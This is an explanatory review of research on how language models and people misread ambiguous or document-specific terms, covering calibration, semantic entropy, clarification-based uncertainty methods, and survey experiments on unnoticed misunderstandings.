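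A high average can hide errors on less common senses, as with "Pt" in clinical notes. Sumanathilaka and colleagues note that BabelNet, a large multilingual dictionary, lists 49 meanings for "bank", including an aircraft manoeuvre and the slope of a road on a bend. They cite several studies from 2023 to 2025 in which models often misread rare or field-specific senses. The models of late 2026 are probably better at this, but that can't be confirmed from the lexEN score.

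### General and medical models on clinical jargon

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested whether extra training in a field makes a model better at that field's terms. They used two small models, a general version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a version with further training on medical text.

In the first task, the model saw a medical term in a sentence from a patient's record and chose its definition from five options. The four wrong options were definitions of similar medical terms. The wrong options for "aorta", for example, described other blood vessels. The general model scored 76.1% and the medical model 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The task tests whether a model knows what a term means in medicine, but not whether it can choose between a word's medical sense and another sense.

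In the second task, the models had to decide whether a term in a record was medical jargon, meaning specialised terminology that a layperson would probably not understand. Guessing would score 50%. The general model scored 58.8% and the medical model 53.1%. The general model still scored higher when Keng and Sun reworded the question or reversed the order of the answers.

The two models made opposite errors. In 368 cases only the medical model was wrong, and in 367 of these it mistook an ordinary word, such as "elevated" or "vaccination", for jargon. In 197 cases only the general model was wrong, and in 196 of these it failed to recognise jargon. It missed "dressings" in a sentence about a surgical drain and skin staples, and "compression" in a sentence about treating swelling before an operation.

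Keng and Sun infer that the general model took "dressings" in its culinary sense. They may be right, but the task didn't test how the model interpreted the word. A model could interpret "dressings" as wound coverings and still answer that a layperson would know the word, which is arguably true. The answer the researchers counted as wrong therefore doesn't show that the model used the culinary sense.

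The medical model's errors are easier to interpret. It seems to have treated the clinical setting as strong evidence that any word in it was technical. Keng and Sun partly corrected this by adjusting how much each of the model's internal components contributed to its answer. The change fixed 270 false alarms and introduced 146 new misses, which raised accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1%. They conclude that the medical training had mainly amplified tendencies already in the general model.

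This evidence comes from only one pair of small models, and the medical version's training may have had other peculiarities. But any system that gives too much weight to the user's field could make the same mistake. An assistant that learns a user is a chemist should treat the analytical senses as more likely. But chemists also develop diagnostic tests, and one who asks about missed infections probably means the diagnostic sense.

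### What models represent internally

These tests show which sense a model chooses, but not how. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) looked inside three models, from GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to a version of Qwen2.5 (32 billion). A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every word. The researchers compared these numbers for the same word in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about depositing money.

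In all three models, the lists of numbers for the two uses differed most in the middle layers and then became more similar again. In Qwen2.5, the typical distance between the lists (0 means they point in the same direction) was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late ones. The model's predictions for the next word, however, grew steadily further apart and differed most near the end.

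The researchers tested whether the late layers still carried the difference by copying the numbers for a word from one sentence into the other. In a late layer, about 95% of the model's ten most likely next words then matched those for the sentence the numbers came from. In an early layer, about 24% matched for Qwen2.5. The late layers therefore still determined what the model would write next, even though the two uses looked more alike there.

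This could matter for an assistant that looks up a term in the user's files. Many search tools compare lists of numbers like these, often from a late layer, to estimate whether two passages are about the same thing. Such a tool might match a question about the slope with a passage about diagnostic sensitivity. Scott and colleagues raise this general concern but did not test a search tool, and many search tools use models with special training for search.

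Some of their sentence pairs are also flawed because the clue to the word's meaning comes after the word. These models read from left to right, so the numbers for a word can't reflect anything that comes later. In "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", for example, the model has read exactly the same words when it reaches "pen". In other pairs the earlier words differ but the decisive clue still comes later, so part of the measured difference may reflect the earlier words and not the sense. The researchers compared their results with sentences that had the same words in a different order and found much smaller distances, but this doesn't rule out an effect of the earlier words, because the reordered sentences had no new words.

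The assay question has the same structure. "Sensitivity" comes before "assay", and any mention of a calibration curve may come a sentence later. A model of this kind therefore has to settle the meaning after reading the word, by combining it with the later clues as it prepares its answer. Once it has written "Lower the cut-off", the rest of the answer is likely to fit the diagnostic sense.

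## Whether a model can tell that its reading may be wrong

An assistant that has misread "sensitivity" can still avoid misleading the technician if it has some warning that the word could mean something else. It could then ask what the technician means, or at least say which meaning it has assumed. But most of the warning signals researchers have studied measure doubt about the facts rather than about what the user means.

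Researchers call a model's doubt *epistemic* if it comes from missing knowledge and *aleatoric* if it would remain however much the model knew. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of each. A model that can't do arithmetic will be unsure about "What is 2+3?" until it learns arithmetic. More knowledge won't help a model answer "Who is the president of this country?" if nothing indicates which country is meant.

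A model can be almost certain of a fact but very unsure what the user means. Suppose it is 99% sure that lowering the cut-off raises diagnostic sensitivity, but there is only a 31% chance that the user means the diagnostic sense, as in the earlier example of the flat calibration curve. The chance that the answer is both true and what the user needs is 0.99 × 0.31, or about 31%. If the assistant reports that it is 99% sure, it will badly mislead the user, even though the figure is accurate for the fact.

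### Stated confidence

The simplest signal is the model's own estimate, usually from 0 to 100, of how likely its answer is to be right. The estimate is most useful if the model has good calibration, meaning that its answers are right about as often as its confidence implies. (This has nothing to do with a chemist's calibration curve.)

Current models vary a lot in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of about 98 but got only about 82% of its answers right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean inputs and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried in other material.

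*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions using the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A wrong answer given with 98% confidence scores 0.96, while one given with 60% confidence scores 0.36. The most accurate model did not have the best calibration, and several models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random with suitably low confidence. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better.

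Training a model in a field doesn't necessarily help it with that field's vocabulary. Keng and Sun also measured calibration on their two clinical jargon tasks and found a sharp difference between the general and medical versions of Llama. The medical version's answers were harder to trust when its confidence was high, which is when users would be most inclined to believe them.

Even a perfectly calibrated model could not identify the users it has misread. In the earlier example, 900 of 1,000 users meant the diagnostic sense. If all 1,000 send the same question and the model always assumes that sense with 90% confidence, its calibration is perfect, but the 100 users it misreads see the same 90% confidence as everyone else.

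AUROC is a common measure of how well a warning score separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the chance that the score ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In this example the AUROC is 0.5, and a better model could not raise it because the messages are identical. The 90% is still useful because it gives the assistant a reason to tell all 1,000 users which meaning it assumed.

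### Agreement across repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The comparison should ignore wording: "lower the cut-off" and "use a lower threshold" are the same advice. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. They then calculate how widely the answers spread across the groups. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a version of the formula that needs only the number of answers in each group:

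$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \log p_k$$

Here $M$ is the number of groups and $p_k$ is the share of the answers in group $k$. Suppose a model answers the assay question ten times. Seven answers recommend lowering the cut-off, two recommend a probe with a stronger response, and one recommends reducing the noise in the blanks. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

$$H = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

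It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and tasks, mostly general knowledge, biology and arithmetic questions. The average AUROC for predicting errors was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that treats every difference in wording as a difference in the answer. The researchers point out that the method cannot help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception in training. If an assistant recommends lowering the cut-off ten times out of ten, the entropy is 0 even if it misunderstood the user. The models tested are now old, but newer models have the same limit.

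(The vocabulary of this research is itself overloaded. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for an error that is arbitrary, so that asking again may give a different answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the same word for errors that recur however the user phrases the question. Someone who read that a tool "detects confabulations" could expect it to catch exactly the errors it misses.)

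Entropy also doesn't show which kind of doubt caused the disagreement. Suppose a user asks whether to raise or lower the cut-off of a particular PCR kit to catch more cases, and the model answers "raise" seven times, "lower" twice and "leave it alone" once. The entropy is again 0.80. But the question is clear, so the assistant should look in the kit's manual instead of annoying the user with a clarifying question.

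Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that ambiguity in a question makes uncertainty scores less reliable as warnings of error. They tested six scores on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One of their datasets was AmbigQA, a collection of real search questions with human labels for ambiguity. On unambiguous questions, high uncertainty usually meant a high error rate. On ambiguous ones, the error rate was similar whether the uncertainty was high or low. They also cite a proof by Tomov and colleagues that scores based on agreement are guaranteed to track a model's lack of knowledge only when the question has no ambiguity.

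Staliūnaitė and colleagues improved predictions of error by first estimating whether each question was ambiguous. For "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", valid answers include 256, the total, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor based on entropy alone gave a 73.8% chance of error, and the improved version gave 0.0%. The researchers counted any valid answer as correct, which is reasonable for catching factual errors. But someone who wanted the other number would still get the wrong answer, and would no longer get a warning. An assistant that handles jargon should use an ambiguity estimate to decide how to respond, not to suppress the warning.

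The ambiguity estimate was also fairly weak, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA, depending on the model, and 0.61 to 0.65 on two other datasets.

### Comparing answers to clarified questions

Hou and colleagues developed a more direct way to separate the two kinds of doubt. A model first writes several clarified versions of the question, each specifying one reading. It then answers every version several times. If the versions get different answers, the original question was ambiguous in a way that matters. If the model gives inconsistent answers to a single clarified version, it probably doesn't know the answer. In symbols, with $Y$ as the answer and $C$ as the clarification,

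$$H(Y) = I(Y; C) + \mathbb{E}_C\left[H(Y \mid C)\right]$$

The left side is the total entropy. The first term on the right measures disagreement between the clarified versions, and the second is the average entropy within each version.

This separates the two cases that both had an entropy of 0.80. For the assay question, suppose seven of ten clarifications specify the diagnostic sense, two the slope and one the detection limit, and the model always gives the same advice for a given sense. All of the entropy then comes from disagreement between the clarified versions, which is a good reason to ask the user. For the PCR question, every clarified version means the same thing and gets the same mixture of "raise", "lower" and "leave it alone", so all of the entropy comes from variation among the answers to each version.

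The method depends on finding the right clarifications. In a test on 200 AmbigQA questions, with GPT-3.5 answering, Hou and colleagues measured how well different signals identified the ambiguous ones:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy over repeated answers | 0.549 |
| Asking the model how likely the question is to be ambiguous | 0.550 |
| Disagreement between clarifications written by GPT-4 | 0.717 |
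| Disagreement between clarifications written by human annotators | 0.898 |

These models are from 2023, and today's would probably write better clarifications. The difference between the last two rows still shows how much worse a system can do when it fails to generate the right readings.

### When a model does not know the other sense

A model can only compare the readings it can produce. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) builds this limit into its definition of ambiguity. Its example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The question has at least two valid answers whichever model receives it, which the researchers call *world ambiguity*. But a model that knows only the 2016 film can give only one. A question's *model ambiguity* is the number of valid answers that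 a particular model can supply.

Some of their test questions depend on the same kind of difference between fields as "sensitivity" does. For example, whether a red bell pepper is a fruit or a vegetable depends on whether the person asking is thinking as a botanist or a cook. A model that had read only cookbooks would answer "vegetable" every time, so there would be no disagreement among its answers to detect.

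To estimate which answers a model can supply, Tang and colleagues ask it six times to list every plausible answer. For each answer on the combined list, the model writes a clarified question that should lead to that answer, then answers the question ten times. They keep the answer if it appears in at least six of the ten attempts. The model should decline to answer if no answers remain, give the answer if one remains, and ask for clarification if more than one remains.

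The researchers tested four models. Larger models could give more of the valid answers, but even GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, fell well short of giving all of them.

A model may omit a meaning that it could explain if asked. On 100 questions that the researchers checked by hand, the method recovered an average of 68% of the answers that GPT-5.5 could give once the question was explicit. An adapted version of Hou and colleagues' method recovered 85%, although Tang and colleagues tuned it separately for each model and dataset. An assistant might therefore explain the slope of a calibration curve well when asked about it, but omit it when listing what "sensitivity" could mean.

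The rule for choosing a response is reasonable in that a model with only one answer has no alternative to give, but a user who meant the other sense gets an answer based on an unstated assumption. The rule also leaves out readings that a model can identify but can't answer. A model might be able to identify "sensitivity" as chemists' term for a slope but not explain how to make the slope steeper. Asking which sense the technician meant could still be useful. A model that consistently repeats a factual error will also pass the check, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge.

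### Familiar words with local meanings

A meaning specific to one document is especially difficult because a model can know every general sense of a word and still not know how that document uses it. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Under the definition, that clause doesn't cover a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list, but GPT-5.6-terra got this wrong when it saw only the reporting clause. Nothing in that clause suggests that the word has a narrow meaning.

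Wu and Xiao tested models on four-option multiple-choice questions like this one, with and without the definition. The material came from commercial contracts, the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities, the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange, and two vocabularies they invented for a trading desk and a restaurant group. For the invented vocabularies, they decided in advance which terms would be common words with a new meaning, which would be made-up words, and which would keep their usual meaning.

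The models were GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-6-astra and two versions of DeepSeek Flash. Both GPT models could apply an unfamiliar definition when given one. On 1,244 items in which the prompt gave a word a new meaning, GPT-5.6-terra used that meaning 95.0% of the time, GPT-6-astra 99.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 63.0%.

The table shows how the models answered 456 questions from the invented vocabularies without seeing the definition. The last two columns show how well two signals identified DeepSeek's errors.

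| Type of word | Errors, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Errors, GPT-6-astra | AUROC, disagreement across ten answers | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% | 0.557 | 0.463 |
| Made-up word | 25.3% | 12.7% | 0.641 | 0.715 |
| Word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% | 0.603 | 0.644 |

Both models made the most errors on the redefined common words, even though the made-up words were rarer. Presumably this is because a made-up word has no familiar meaning to misapply, just as a technician would look up "heteroscedasticity" but not "sensitivity".

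The warning signals were also weakest for the redefined words. Neither AUROC differed clearly from 0.5. The 0.463 means that DeepSeek's confidence was, if anything, slightly higher when it was wrong. Entropy over the ten answers ranked the questions exactly as disagreement did, so it added nothing. (The answers were choices among four options, so this is a narrower test than Farquhar and colleagues' entropy over free-form answers.)

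Many of the errors also recurred when the model answered again. On a larger set of 761 questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 wrong on the first attempt. Wu and Xiao then sampled ten more answers to each question. For 93 of the 229 (41%), all ten repeated the same wrong answer. Taking a majority vote corrected only 38% of the errors overall and 35% of those on redefined common words.

The 41% is less precise than it looks, because in another 61 of the 229 cases all ten new answers were correct. The first answer should have been the model's most likely one, so chance alone is unlikely to explain so many complete reversals. The two runs may have differed in some other way.

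A second model would not have been a reliable check either. DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong. Wu and Xiao would expect 29% if the two models' errors were unrelated.

They also tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that reports a confidence score with each answer. Without definitions, the score identified Jev's errors with an AUROC of 0.636 to 0.660 across the invented vocabularies, Reddit and contracts. With a short explanation drafted from the source, the AUROC rose to between 0.790 and 0.868. The explanation also removed most of the errors (on the invented vocabularies, the error rate fell from 41.8% to 4.6%), so the two sets of AUROCs are measured on different mistakes. Still, the pattern is consistent with confidence working reasonably well once the model has the right reading and poorly before that.

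These figures don't prove that models are bad at judging their own knowledge. If a passage contains no hint of a special definition, even an ideal reader might not know which words to doubt. The study also reports stated confidence only for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Jev, so GPT-6-astra's might have been a better guide.

### What a definition repairs

Wu and Xiao found that having the model define the term before answering, a remedy that doesn't depend on it noticing that a definition is missing, barely helped. On the 761 questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash was right 69.9% of the time without a definition and 70.8% of the time with one it wrote from general knowledge. The model's own definitions corrected 86 errors but introduced 79.

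The definition from the source raised accuracy to 96.6%, correcting 209 errors and introducing 6. A short explanation that a model wrote from the source did almost as well, at 94.9%. So the benefit came from the information in the source, not from simply having a definition.

Part of the improvement could come from matching words, because a definition sometimes shares vocabulary with the correct option. Wu and Xiao therefore looked separately at 180 questions where a simple test found no such clue. Accuracy on these harder questions was 61.7% without a definition, rose to 91.1% with the source's definition and fell to 54.4% with the model's own.

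Definitions helped less in real contracts. On 1,500 questions, they raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%, correcting 163 of the original 320 errors but introducing 83 new ones. Some contract definitions depend on other parts of the document, such as an exhibit, so the definition alone may not be enough. On a separate set of 671 contract questions, built differently, definitions in their original wording raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%. The benefit evidently depends a lot on how closely the question follows the definition.

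Models wrote most of the questions and their official answers, and some of those answers are doubtful. When two other models checked 20 questions from each source, both supported the official answer for 18 questions from the invented vocabularies, 13 from the contracts, 5 from the exchange and 3 from Reddit. One of the researchers reviewed 27 of the 80 and judged 14 invalid or insufficiently supported. That proportion overstates the problem, since the researcher chose 17 of the 27 because the checking models had disagreed. Removing the 14 left the count of stable errors at 93 of 229. I would give the most weight to the results from the invented vocabularies, where the answers are clearest, and very little to those from Reddit or the exchange.

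The multiple-choice format also limits the findings, because real users don't offer four options and the models could not ask a question, decline to answer or search the document. The questions were designed to expose a missing definition, so the 44% error rate doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice.

The one good predictor of errors that Wu and Xiao found was how little probability a small model (Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters) gave to the official answer. It identified DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors with an AUROC of 0.848 and GPT-6-astra's with 0.809. This measure could help researchers choose hard questions for a test, but an assistant in conversation can't use it because it doesn't have the official answer.

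### Models that reject correct definitions

A model can also doubt too much. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) asked six model configurations whether definitions were correct, using 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary and a falsified version of each.

Some falsified definitions left out an important phrase. For example, the standard defines a "hyperparameter" as a variable that sets a neural network's structure and training, and the false version omits "of a neural network". Others replaced key words with related ones, such as "terms" with "relation".

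The researchers expected models to accept the correct definitions and miss the subtle changes. For most models, the opposite happened:

| Model | Correct definitions accepted | False definitions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% |
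| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% |

A model that rejected every definition would score 100% in the last column, so the two columns need to be read together. Every model averages between 56% and 69% across the two, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.2 without reasoning caught the most false definitions mainly because it rejected nearly everything.

Ejaz and colleagues read samples of the models' explanations. When models rejected a correct definition, they usually misread it or invented a fault. In 62% of the sampled cases from GPT-5.2 with reasoning, however, the criticism was accurate but held the definition to a higher level of detail than the standard requires. The models were asked only whether the definition was "correct" and weren't told which standard to use, so a strict answer is sometimes reasonable.

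A model that knows a subject well can also overlook missing information. The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that remain inactive until a failure occurs "in a primary element". When the researchers removed that phrase, GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted the definition and supplied the missing condition in its own explanation. An assistant could likewise fill in the missing context of a user's question from its usual assumptions and then treat the question as complete.

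The study used one prompt and one standard, and stronger models have since come out. Still, it suggests that asking a model whether it has the right definition is a poor way to decide when it should ask a clarifying question. Most of these models would flag a possible error so often that the flag would carry little information. Ejaz and colleagues recommend defining important terms in the prompt, even standard ones.

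### When to ask and when to look the term up

For the assay question, the most promising signal comes from comparing clarified versions. Leading models probably know all three senses of "sensitivity", because standards and many articles explain them. An assistant can list the senses, work out its advice for each, and see that a technician would do something different in each case. That gives it a reason to ask, although whether the question is worth the interruption also depends on how serious a mistake would be. If every sense led to the same advice, the assistant could give that advice without asking.

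Low confidence and disagreement between repeated answers are weaker reasons to ask the user, because the assistant may be unsure about a fact that the user doesn't know either. In that case it should look up the fact. The assistant should make the comparison even when its confidence is high and its answers are consistent, since a stable misreading produces both.

An assistant should check whether a document defines its own terms, regardless of how uncertain the model is about their meaning. Contracts usually capitalise the terms they define, so an assistant can look up every capitalised term, including those that seem obvious. It should also fetch any clause or exhibit that the definition mentions. Ordinary search may miss the definition. In Wu and Xiao's contract experiments, the search tool retrieved the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

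*On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could find equivalent specialist terms for translators. Results varied by model and field, and the study recommends using models alongside term databases and collections of specialist texts, not in place of them.

When the assistant has no glossary and can't think of another sense of a term, it can still ask, "Does your laboratory's protocol define 'sensitivity'?" That question can help even if neither the assistant nor the technician knows the alternatives.

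## Why people often miss a mismatch in meaning

If an assistant misreads "sensitivity" and has no warning that it may be wrong, only the user can catch the mistake. Some of the best evidence on how often people notice such mismatches comes from survey interviews, where researchers can compare what a question's writer meant by a word with what the respondent took it to mean.

### Common ground

People in a conversation rely on *common ground*, the knowledge they share and believe they share. A supervisor who asks a technician for "more sensitivity" doesn't define the word, because the supervisor expects anyone in the laboratory to know it. This usually saves time. But if the supervisor means the detection limit and the technician thinks the request is about the cut-off, each may take the other's easy use of the word as a sign that they agree.

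*Bringing Features of Human Dialogue to Web Surveys* (Conrad, Schober and Coiner, 2007) contrasts two theories of how people understand each other. In the "message model", words carry their meaning, so a listener who knows the words will understand the speaker. In the collaborative view, which the researchers favour, people also need to check that they have understood. They check only as much as the situation seems to require, so air traffic controllers confirm details that guests at a party would let pass.

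A misunderstanding can go unnoticed because people have little reason to suspect a familiar word. When people read a question, they normally assume the person asking chose words they would understand. Psychologists call this the presumption of interpretability.

### Is a floor lamp furniture?

Many survey organisations tell interviewers to read each question exactly as written. If a respondent asks what a word means, the interviewer is supposed to say something like "whatever it means to you", to avoid influencing the answer. Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004) tested how this rule affects accuracy in *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews*.

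In one experiment, 55 professional interviewers telephoned 109 people in a laboratory and asked 12 questions from US government surveys. One was "Has Kelly purchased or had expenses for household furniture?" The respondents answered about fictional people, using receipts, floor plans and job descriptions that the interviewers couldn't see. The agencies had defined the important words in writing, so every question had a known correct answer.

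Half of the scenarios were easy, such as a receipt for an end table, which is clearly a furniture purchase. The other half were hard, such as a receipt for a floor lamp. The lamp does not count as furniture because the official definition puts it under lamps and lighting fixtures, as Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020) explain in *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*.

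The researchers varied whether interviewers could explain a word only on request or also whenever they thought it would help. They also varied whether interviewers had to read out the official definition or could paraphrase it. The accuracy figures in this table come from Conrad and Schober's review *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*, and the interview lengths come from the experiment's report.

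| When interviewers could explain a word | How they explained it | Accuracy in hard cases | Median interview length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 28% | 3.4 minutes |
| Only on request | Official wording | 59% | 7.8 minutes |
| Only on request | Own words | 55% | 7.4 minutes |
| On request or unprompted | Official wording | 66% | 7.6 minutes |
| On request or unprompted | Own words | 87% | 11.5 minutes |

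In the easy cases, answers were almost always correct whichever method the interviewer used. In the hard cases, giving interviewers complete freedom to explain raised accuracy from 28% to 87%. It also made the interviews over three times as long, partly because interviewers explained words that respondents already understood. The number of words used on easy cases more than quadrupled.

When respondents could ask for an explanation, they did so for 47.0% of the hard questions and 15.8% of the easy ones. They evidently had some sense of when they needed help, but they didn't ask about more than half of the hard questions, even though they had heard beforehand that the questions might use ordinary words in unusual ways. Conrad and Schober report in *Clarifying Survey Questions When Respondents Don't Know They Need Clarification* that these respondents were 61.7% accurate in the hard cases.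 (The four groups in the table that could ask average slightly higher, about 67%.)

An explanation helped only if it addressed the point in doubt. In 46 hard cases, interviewers gave accurate information from the definition but left out the relevant part. Respondents answered 33% of these correctly, compared with 27% when they got no explanation. A vague hedge from an assistant might help as little.

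### When people answer about their own lives

The experiment made half of the questions hard on purpose, so it can't show how often people run into such cases. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, therefore interviewed 227 people from a national sample twice, roughly a week apart, about their own homes and purchases. In the first interview, interviewers explained nothing. In the second, half of the respondents again got no explanations, and the other half had an interviewer who could explain the questions freely.

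Respondents changed 22% of their answers when the second interviewer could explain the questions, and 11% when the interviewer couldn't. The changes were probably improvements, since Hubbard and colleagues report that 95% of the "yes" answers about purchases were based on items that fit the official definition when interviewers could explain, compared with 57% when they couldn't. From these results, Conrad and Schober estimate in their review that about 11% of questions were hard for the person answering. That is far below the 50% found in the laboratory, but it would still mean about one hard question per person in a ten-question survey.

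Respondents in this survey asked for an explanation only 4% of the time. This figure probably understates how often they had doubts, because interviewers often explained a word before anyone could ask. In 56% of the cases where interviewers explained a word, the researchers found no sign of confusion in what the respondent had said.

A laboratory study gives clearer evidence that people don't notice the mismatch. Respondents answered questions about their own smoking by telephone. The interviewers almost never offered explanations, and the respondents almost never asked for any. Yet a questionnaire afterwards showed that respondents had misunderstood the key concepts 49% of the time, on average.

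Survey respondents misunderstood words as ordinary as "smoking" and "cigarettes". When asked whether they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives, some counted cigars, pipes or marijuana. Others left out cigarettes they had only taken a puff from or had not bought themselves. In a later study of 125 people, the survey misclassified 10% of them as smokers or nonsmokers because of such differences.

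Many of the differences did not affect people's answers, however. In the later study, respondents' understanding differed from the official definition in at least one way more than 59% of the time, but only 45% of those differences led respondents to change their answer after reading the definition. For example, someone who has never smoked anything will answer "no" to a question about smoking whether or not cigars count.

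People can discuss a word and still understand it differently. *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?* (Schober, Suessbrick and Conrad, 2018) found that people sometimes still misunderstood a question after talking about its meaning with the interviewer.

### Warnings increase look-ups, but not selectively

Perhaps the telephone respondents had doubts but found it awkward to ask a stranger what "furniture" means. To remove that awkwardness, Conrad and colleagues put the same questions and scenarios on a computer, where respondents could click on a highlighted word to see its definition. They told some of the 54 participants only that definitions were available. They warned others that they might answer incorrectly without the definitions, because the people who wrote the questions might have something different in mind.

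People who were told only that definitions were available looked them up about 23% of the time. The warning raised that to about 81%, and it raised accuracy in the hard cases from 52.1% to 81.1%. A group with no access to definitions scored 40.9%.

Effort or embarrassment probably explains part of why people didn't ask for help on the telephone, since people with a similar warning asked an interviewer in only 47% of the hard cases. But even when help was easy to get, most people didn't click for it if they had no reason to doubt their own understanding.

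The warning didn't teach people which words to doubt. Whether or not they had received it, they looked up definitions about as often for easy cases as for hard ones. They did answer the easy questions faster, in 31.7 seconds on average compared with 39.1, so they may have skimmed the definitions they didn't need. A general warning from an assistant that technical terms can be ambiguous might similarly send users to check words that were never in doubt. (Including part of a definition in the question also led to more look-ups in another experiment.)

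The computer could also offer help to some participants when they took a long time to answer. Only 8 of these 22 people received a definition this way. People with the warning usually clicked before the offer appeared, and people without it usually answered too quickly to trigger it. Slow responses are a poor sign of misunderstanding if people who misunderstand don't doubt their understanding.

In a second experiment, with 114 people and no warning, accuracy in the hard cases was 24% without definitions, 35% when people could click for them, and 70% when the definition always appeared beside the question. Always showing the definition helped more than making it available on request, although people still got 30% of the hard cases wrong.

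People are more willing to look up a word that looks technical. Conrad, Couper and colleagues (2006), in *Use and Non-use of Clarification Features in Web Surveys*, asked 2,871 people how much they ate of various foods and nutrients. Some saw technical terms, such as "polyunsaturated fatty acid", and others saw ordinary ones, such as "vegetables". Only 13.8% of those who answered these questions looked up any definition, and 89% of the definitions they requested were for technical terms. Yet one definition of "vegetables" included French fries and potato chips, which many people would not have counted. Similarly, readers are probably more willing to look up "heteroscedasticity" than "sensitivity".

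### Everyday words in medicine

In the survey questions, people mostly disagreed about how far a single meaning extends, such as whether furniture includes lamps. Medical phrases are closer to the problem of overloaded terms, because the medical meaning can be the opposite of the everyday one. For *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*, Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022) surveyed 215 adults at the Minnesota State Fair who had no medical training.

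| Phrase | What it means | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Negative cancer screening results | The test found no cancer | 96% |
| "Your chest x-ray was unremarkable" | Good news | 80% |
| "Your nodes are positive" | The cancer has spread | 67% |
| "Neuro exam is grossly intact" | Good news | 41% |
| "The findings on the x-ray were quite impressive" | Generally bad news | 21% |
| "Have you been febrile?" | Have you had a fever? | 9% |
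| "Occult infection" | A hidden infection | 2% |

The results for "impressive" and "febrile" probably reflect different problems. For "impressive", participants chose between good news, bad news and unsure. Guessing between good and bad would be right half the time, so a score of 21% suggests that the everyday meaning misled people, although some of the wrong answers may have been "unsure". For "febrile", participants had to write their own explanation, and many may not have known the word. "Occult" also required a written answer, but there the everyday meaning did interfere, since more people thought the infection had something to do with a curse than knew it was hidden.

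Participants also rated their confidence after each question. In general, the more confident they were, the more likely they were to be right. This seems to conflict with the survey experiments, in which people often failed to ask for help they needed. One possible explanation is that Gotlieb and colleagues asked people directly how sure they were, which may bring out useful doubts that people don't stop to consider in ordinary conversation. The relationship is also only a tendency, so many people could still have been confident and wrong.

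About 65% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 35% of the US population. But education made a clear difference for only two of the 13 phrases, so a more typical sample might not have done much worse.

### How far people overestimate agreement

People sometimes don't check what a word means to others because they believe everyone understands it the same way. Marti, Wu and colleagues measured this belief in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023). They recruited 1,799 people online and asked half about animals and half about US politicians. A typical question was whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Participants also estimated how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

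Each question appeared twice, and people repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so they were not guessing. But two people chosen at random agreed only 50% of the time. The researchers grouped people with similar patterns of answers, then applied a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a sample has missed. They concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different meanings across the population.

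The study measured differences in what people associate with a word, and most of those differences would never cause a misunderstanding. People who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale can still point to the same bird. So the finding doesn't mean that "penguin" has thirty senses in the way that "sensitivity" has at least three.

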